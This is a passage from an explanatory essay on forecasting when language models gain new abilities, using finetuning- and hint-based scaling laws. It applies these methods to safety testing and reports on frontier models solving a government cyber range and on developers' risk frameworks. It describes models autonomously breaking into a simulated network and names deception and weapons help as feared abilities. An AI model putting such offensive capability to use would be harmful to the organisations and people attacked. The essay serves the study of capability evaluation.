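This approach is more direct than finetuning because it measures the quantity the forecaster wants to predict. It doesn't work on tests where guessing succeeds, though, which rules out all of Snell's four benchmarks except GSM8K. A model with no knowledge gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and that hides any small improvement. The approach also takes more compute as the success rate shrinks, since a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts needs about 100,000 attempts per problem. Hu and colleagues found that success on some tasks rose faster than the formula predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. On those tasks, extrapolating from small models would predict that the ability emerges later than it does.

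### How the method fits with other findings

Among these works, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) assess Snell's method most fully, in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They credit it with anticipating emergent abilities, but note that it reaches only about four times ahead in training compute and that nobody knows why finetuning moves the point of emergence. Both criticisms are fair, and Snell and colleagues had already made them.

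In their survey, however, Berti and colleagues misstate the main result, writing that the method anticipates abilities "up to four times earlier than traditional methods". The factor of four compares two amounts of training compute, as explained above, not two forecasting methods. Snell and colleagues knew of no earlier method that used only models scoring at chance to predict where an ability would emerge, so they had no such method to compare theirs with. Berti and colleagues also present it as a finding that higher-quality pretraining data makes abilities emerge sooner, but Snell and colleagues took the earlier emergence as evidence that the data was better.

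A study of 56 language models gives the method firmer support. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) located the bend in MMLU scores by pretraining compute instead of loss. For models trained before November 2023, the bend was at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Finetuning these models on questions from other multiple-choice tests moved it to 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs after 6,400 examples, 1.1 × 10²¹ after 16,000, and 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000. Results on GSM8K were similar.

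The shift that Snell's method depends on also occurs in models other than OpenLLaMA. The shift is large, with 64,000 finetuning examples moving the bend in the performance curve to about 23 times less compute. Finetuning can evidently reveal an ability in much weaker models than the ones Snell and colleagues could forecast from. The hard part is using the finetuned models to predict when prompted ones will gain the ability.

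Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mainly studied a different problem that also affects forecasts. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The difference disappeared when all the models got the same finetuning, so the newer models probably scored higher because developers had started to put more exam-like material into pretraining. If a developer does this between one model and the next, few-shot emergence will come earlier than forecast from the earlier model.

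They also tested MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the text of each answer, instead of listing the options and asking for a letter. Scores then rose more smoothly with compute, and the newer models lost their advantage. The point of emergence on the standard MMLU therefore partly reflects when a model learns to handle multiple-choice questions, which fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the jump.

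Berti and colleagues' survey describes a related problem with using loss to measure a model's strength. Elhady and colleagues continued training the 7B LLaMA 2 model on Basque, once with Basque text alone and once with 20% English mixed in. The two versions ended with almost the same loss on Basque text, but only the version trained with some English jumped on multiple-choice tests, by eight points. This doesn't contradict the OpenLLaMA results, where the pretraining data stayed the same, but it shows that loss can mislead a forecaster who mixes checkpoints from before and after a change of data.

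Other tasks may not follow the flat and then rising line that Snell's formula assumes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores were too noisy to show a pattern, had no trend, got worse with scale, went up and down, or rose suddenly. A forecaster who has only chance scores can't tell whether a task will follow Snell's formula.

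Different research groups can even find different scaling trends on the same task. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down with scale in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The groups' experiments differed in model architecture, question format and number of answer options, among other things. CommonsenseQA was also the task where Snell's forecasts were most sensitive to the choice of data, although nobody has shown that the two findings are connected.

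Snell's ranking of the two OpenLLaMA datasets, V1 and V2, relied on loss measured on C4. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. The ranking of V1 and V2 might well also change with the text used to measure loss, especially since V2 added a collection of code.

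### Hints in place of finetuning

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, is the closest successor to the emergence law. The Stanford group left the model's weights unchanged and made the test easier by varying the amount of help, or hint level H. They cite Snell's method, which varied the finetuning data, as an earlier instance of the same idea, which is to vary a second quantity besides scale until weak models begin to succeed, and then work back to the original test.

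They gave the model help in three ways. In truncation, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In masking, it sees the whole solution with a share of the words hidden. In logit mixing, a program takes a stronger model's scores for the possible next tokens, multiplies them by H, and adds them to the scores of the model under test at every token. With all three, H = 0 means no help, which is the original test. This is an advantage over finetuning, because the forecaster doesn't have to decide how many finetuning examples a prompt is equivalent to.

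Accuracy rose smoothly with both scale and help, so they fitted a single formula to all the scores:

Accuracy = max(F, b + (a − b) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ is the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. The constants a and b set the top and bottom of the curve, and F is the score models get before they can do the task. Compute and help enter the formula only through their weighted sum, so a given amount of help always has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor.

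In an invented example, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −47, and the curve runs from 0 to 100% with no separate floor.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint (H = 0) | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 27% | | |

On a real test, the three small models' scores in the first column would be hard to distinguish from zero. The other two columns show how much accuracy changes with compute and with help. Here a full hint raises accuracy as much as a thousandfold increase in compute does, so the unaided model at 10²³ FLOPs should score the same as the model at 10²⁰ FLOPs with a full hint.

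The researchers' main test used Delphi, a series of openly available models with training compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Without hints, all the models below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, and the largest model scored 25.9%. A hinted law fitted with logit mixing to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. A standard law fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

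That is a thousandfold lead from models scoring near the floor, far beyond anything in Snell's experiments. The two methods' results aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and because Snell and colleagues predicted the loss at which scores start to rise, while van Adrichem and colleagues predicted a score. The thousandfold lead also comes from one series of models on one benchmark. It is still impressive, and it suggests that forecasts from weak models are not generally limited to the emergence law's short leads.

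The accuracy of the logit-mixing forecasts depended on having several training runs at each level of compute. With three random seeds at every level below the largest, their mean error was 3.3 points across nine sets of training models, compared with 10.2 points with only the original seed at each level. Snell's fits use a single training run, which could also explain some of their instability, though nobody has checked.

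Logit mixing also needs a good teacher model that divides text into the same tokens as the model being tested. For Delphi, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the worked solution in its prompt. Truncation and masking need only the solutions, but the weakest models benefit little from them. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation, even when given the whole solution. For forecasts more than about ten times ahead in compute, one of these two methods was too low and the other too high, so the researchers averaged them. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hinted laws had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for standard laws.

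Making a test easier isn't enough to show which models are closer to succeeding. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues had a program supply the correct answer with probability H. All models that score zero unaided then get exactly the same hinted scores, so the scores can't be used to rank those models. A useful hint has to leave some of the work to the model, and a better model has to do more with it.

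They also tried repeated sampling as a kind of hint, with more attempts counting as more help. It generally beat the standard law but did worse than the average of truncation and masking.

Another approach forecasts a continuous metric and then converts it into accuracy. Held (2026), whose procedure the Stanford group repeated, uses how well a larger Delphi model will predict the text of the worked solutions as that metric. When fitted only to small models, the forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, because the conversion had to be learned from scores that were all near zero. Held avoided this by fitting the conversion to outside models that could already do the task, but a developer whose next model will be the strongest in the world has no such models to use. Even with the outside models, small errors in the continuous metric became large errors in accuracy, because the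 largest Delphi model is close to the steepest part of the curve relating the two.

Hinted laws have a similar difficulty at the frontier, because somebody has to supply the solutions. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write them. They dropped questions with images, questions that were multiple-choice or otherwise offered a set of possible answers, and questions for which they could not obtain a correct solution, which left 176.

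## What such forecasts could do for safety evaluation

Snell and colleagues want forecasts partly because some of the abilities that all current models lack would be dangerous. They argue that policymakers need time to prepare for deception, help with biological weapons, or malicious software agents. Developers also have to choose architectures and training data, and investors have to commit money, before they know what the finished model will be able to do. Snell had an OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, a grant for research on keeping very capable AI systems safe.

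Snell and colleagues write that high-stakes settings may need forecasts that reach much further ahead than theirs. They don't set out a procedure for regulators or safety teams, so the idea that these groups could use the method is an inference from the results.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which Snell and colleagues cite, had already warned that developers could unintentionally train a model skilled in deception, cyber offence or weapons design. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) used the term "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" for the same concern, that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed.

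### A test that every model fails

When every model so far has failed a test of some dangerous ability, testers can't tell from the results whether the next model will pass. The failures can also mislead, because a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts will fail 12 times in a row 28% of the time. A dozen attempts is a realistic number when each takes many hours.

The usual remedy is to look for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear first and serve as a warning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that the dangerous ability may follow so closely that both appear between two scheduled tests, or that a single underlying cause may produce both at once. *Declare and Justify* (2024) adds that the dangerous ability may not require the precursor, so a developer could build a dangerous model without seeing the warning. There may also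 be too few model generations before a dangerous one to show whether a forecasting method works.

An emergence law avoids part of this problem because the forecaster finetunes on the dangerous task itself and doesn't have to assume that some other ability comes first. But the forecaster does have to assume that the fitted curve holds down to a handful of examples. Timing is also still a problem, because the forecast works at most about a fourfold increase in training compute ahead, and a developer that tests only after a larger increase could miss the warning.

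### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw a jump of this kind in November 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weak route, because AISI wanted to test whether models could find and exploit a route by themselves (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

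| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, says in the article, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

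Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials. The test therefore resembled an attack by someone who already had a foothold in the network. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the results as a lower bound on what they can do.

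These conditions strongly affect what the result means for real companies, but they do less to explain why Sol failed and both Astra models succeeded. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its result of zero applies only to the budget and setup tested.

### Did partial scores give earlier warning?

The mirage argument matters in practice for evaluations that count only complete break-ins, because they apply a right-or-wrong metric to a very long task. The Last Ones, an older AISI range, measures partial progress instead. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. It reports the average number of steps each model completes, so even a model that never finishes gets a score.

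Suppose a model has to complete the 32 steps in order, has the same independent chance at each, and stops at its first failure:

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

The average number of steps more than doubles from the first row to the second, but a tester who ran the model ten times would probably see no complete attack in either case. Real models can retry a failed step, so the figures are only illustrative. Partial credit is also harder to define for Zero Energy, which has no planted route and so no agreed list of steps. Testers could count the machines a model reaches or the privileges it gains, but a model might collect many of these on a path that can't complete the attack.

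Other tests did show that Sol had some of the relevant skills. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real systems and are grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the jump from no solved runs to all of them.

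There were signs on AISI's older ranges too. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported that a newer checkpoint then solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

AISI also tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a task takes human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from less than threefold a year to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed the projections.

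Graded measures therefore gave reason to expect that models would eventually solve harder ranges, but AISI couldn't use them to predict when. A FrontierCyber score of 34 can't be converted into a chance of solving Zero Energy until some models have solved it, and by then the forecast is too late. An emergence law is meant, at least in principle, to estimate that chance before any model has solved the range.

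### How developers' rules use forecasts

Early versions of the companies' safety frameworks tied testing to growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test at every doubling and Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. Snell's leads of 1.9 to 4.3 times are about the size of one such interval. A developer could use a forecast like that to decide to test sooner, but would have little time to build new safeguards.

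Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with their assumptions. An emergence law could contribute to this estimate, but the developer would first have to convert the predicted pretraining loss into compute and then into a date, and each conversion adds error.

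Safety margins also depend on how far a model is from a dangerous ability. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a danger threshold. A model's failure on a test doesn't establish that by itself. Anthropic (2026) restructured the policy in February, and version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" and lists this as a limitation of the company's case on misalignment.

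Anthropic has since relied on an expectation to declare that it had met one threshold, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic first wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, filed on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

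A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements don't contradict each other, since the system card assesses only Mythos 5.2 while the filing concerns the company's expected research progress. The filing shows that a developer can act on a forecast before any model has demonstrated the ability. But that forecast was a judgement about the pace of a whole research programme, while an emergence law forecasts one task at a time.

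OpenAI's rating of Astra depended more on tests of the model itself. Its framework sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at "High". Early results from Astra's pre-release tests were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out Critical, and AISI's later results supported that rating. Rating a model after testing it protects the public if the developer holds the model back, but it leaves little time for anyone else to prepare.

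### Could the emergence law forecast a dangerous ability?

The first obstacle is training data, since even the smallest useful samples in Snell's experiments often had a few hundred examples. Exam questions and maths problems are available in the thousands, but for a test like Zero Energy each example might be a full record of a successful break-in. A few hundred examples of biological weapons design would be hard to obtain and dangerous to store. Safety teams could finetune on smaller, safer tasks, but the forecasts would then cover only those tasks, and the teams would need a separate argument that they apply to the dangerous one.

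The forecaster also needs access to several checkpoints of different strengths, with permission to finetune them. A developer has these from its own training runs, but an outside institute would have to negotiate for them. Access to one finished model isn't enough, even with its safeguards off.

The link between pretraining loss and ability may be the hardest problem, because much of what developers now do after pretraining can raise ability without lowering pretraining loss. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also give models tools and let them use more computation on each answer, a subject Snell has studied separately. Snell and colleagues caution that models trained differently, for instance by distillation (learning from another model's outputs), may not have the same abilities at the same loss. Van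 Adrichem and colleagues likewise call pretraining loss an imperfect proxy for ability.

Sol failed on Zero Energy. If it could have succeeded with more tokens, then the pretraining loss at which the ability emerges depends on the token budget. A forecaster could make a forecast for a fixed combination of token budget, tools and later training, but it would stop applying once the developer changed any of them, which happens often.

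Snell and colleagues also question how well their method would work for agents. Finetuning a model on many tasks at once with limited data often does little for its general abilities. An agent that attacks a network has to plan, write code, read error messages and recover from mistakes, so finetuning may help it less than it helps a model answering exam questions. Snell and colleagues found the APPS result encouraging but asked for more tests. Hinting might be easier to adapt to agents, since a tester could reveal part of a successful attack, but van Adrichem and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work.

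If finetuning doesn't move the point of emergence for such a task, weak models will still fail after training and the forecaster will find no bend. This result isn't reassuring, because the scores would look the same whether the ability is far away or the method is unsuited to the task.

Forecasting emergence too late is also worse than forecasting it too early, because it leaves people unprepared rather than leading them to take unnecessary precautions. Snell's estimated distributions generally allowed for emergence later than the central forecast, but on CoLA it happened earlier than the whole 90% interval. A safety team would need to allow for emergence earlier than forecast, and four benchmarks are too few to determine how much earlier.

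Even so, forecasting the point of emergence is sensible for some dangers. A model reaches that point well before it becomes reliable, and an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once doesn't need a reliable model.

### What the finetuned scores show now

The same experiments are useful even if the forecast fails. A finetuned model's score measures what someone with that much data could already get the model to do, without extrapolating from a fitted curve. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can finetune them without the developer's permission. For models that stay on a company's servers, the risk depends on whether the company offers finetuning and how well it guards the weights.

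Models can score much higher after finetuning than with prompting alone, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU. A safety team that only prompted the weaker models in that study would have called them incapable. Snell's procedure produces scores for several amounts of finetuning data. The scores after a few hundred or a few thousand examples may be more informative than the score after the full set, because many misusers would have far less data than the 64,000 questions Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used.

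A low score after finetuning is weaker evidence than a high one, because someone with better data or more skill might get a higher score. But if a few hundred examples can make a current model succeed at a dangerous task, the developer has a reason to act on that model, whatever the emergence law predicts for the next one.
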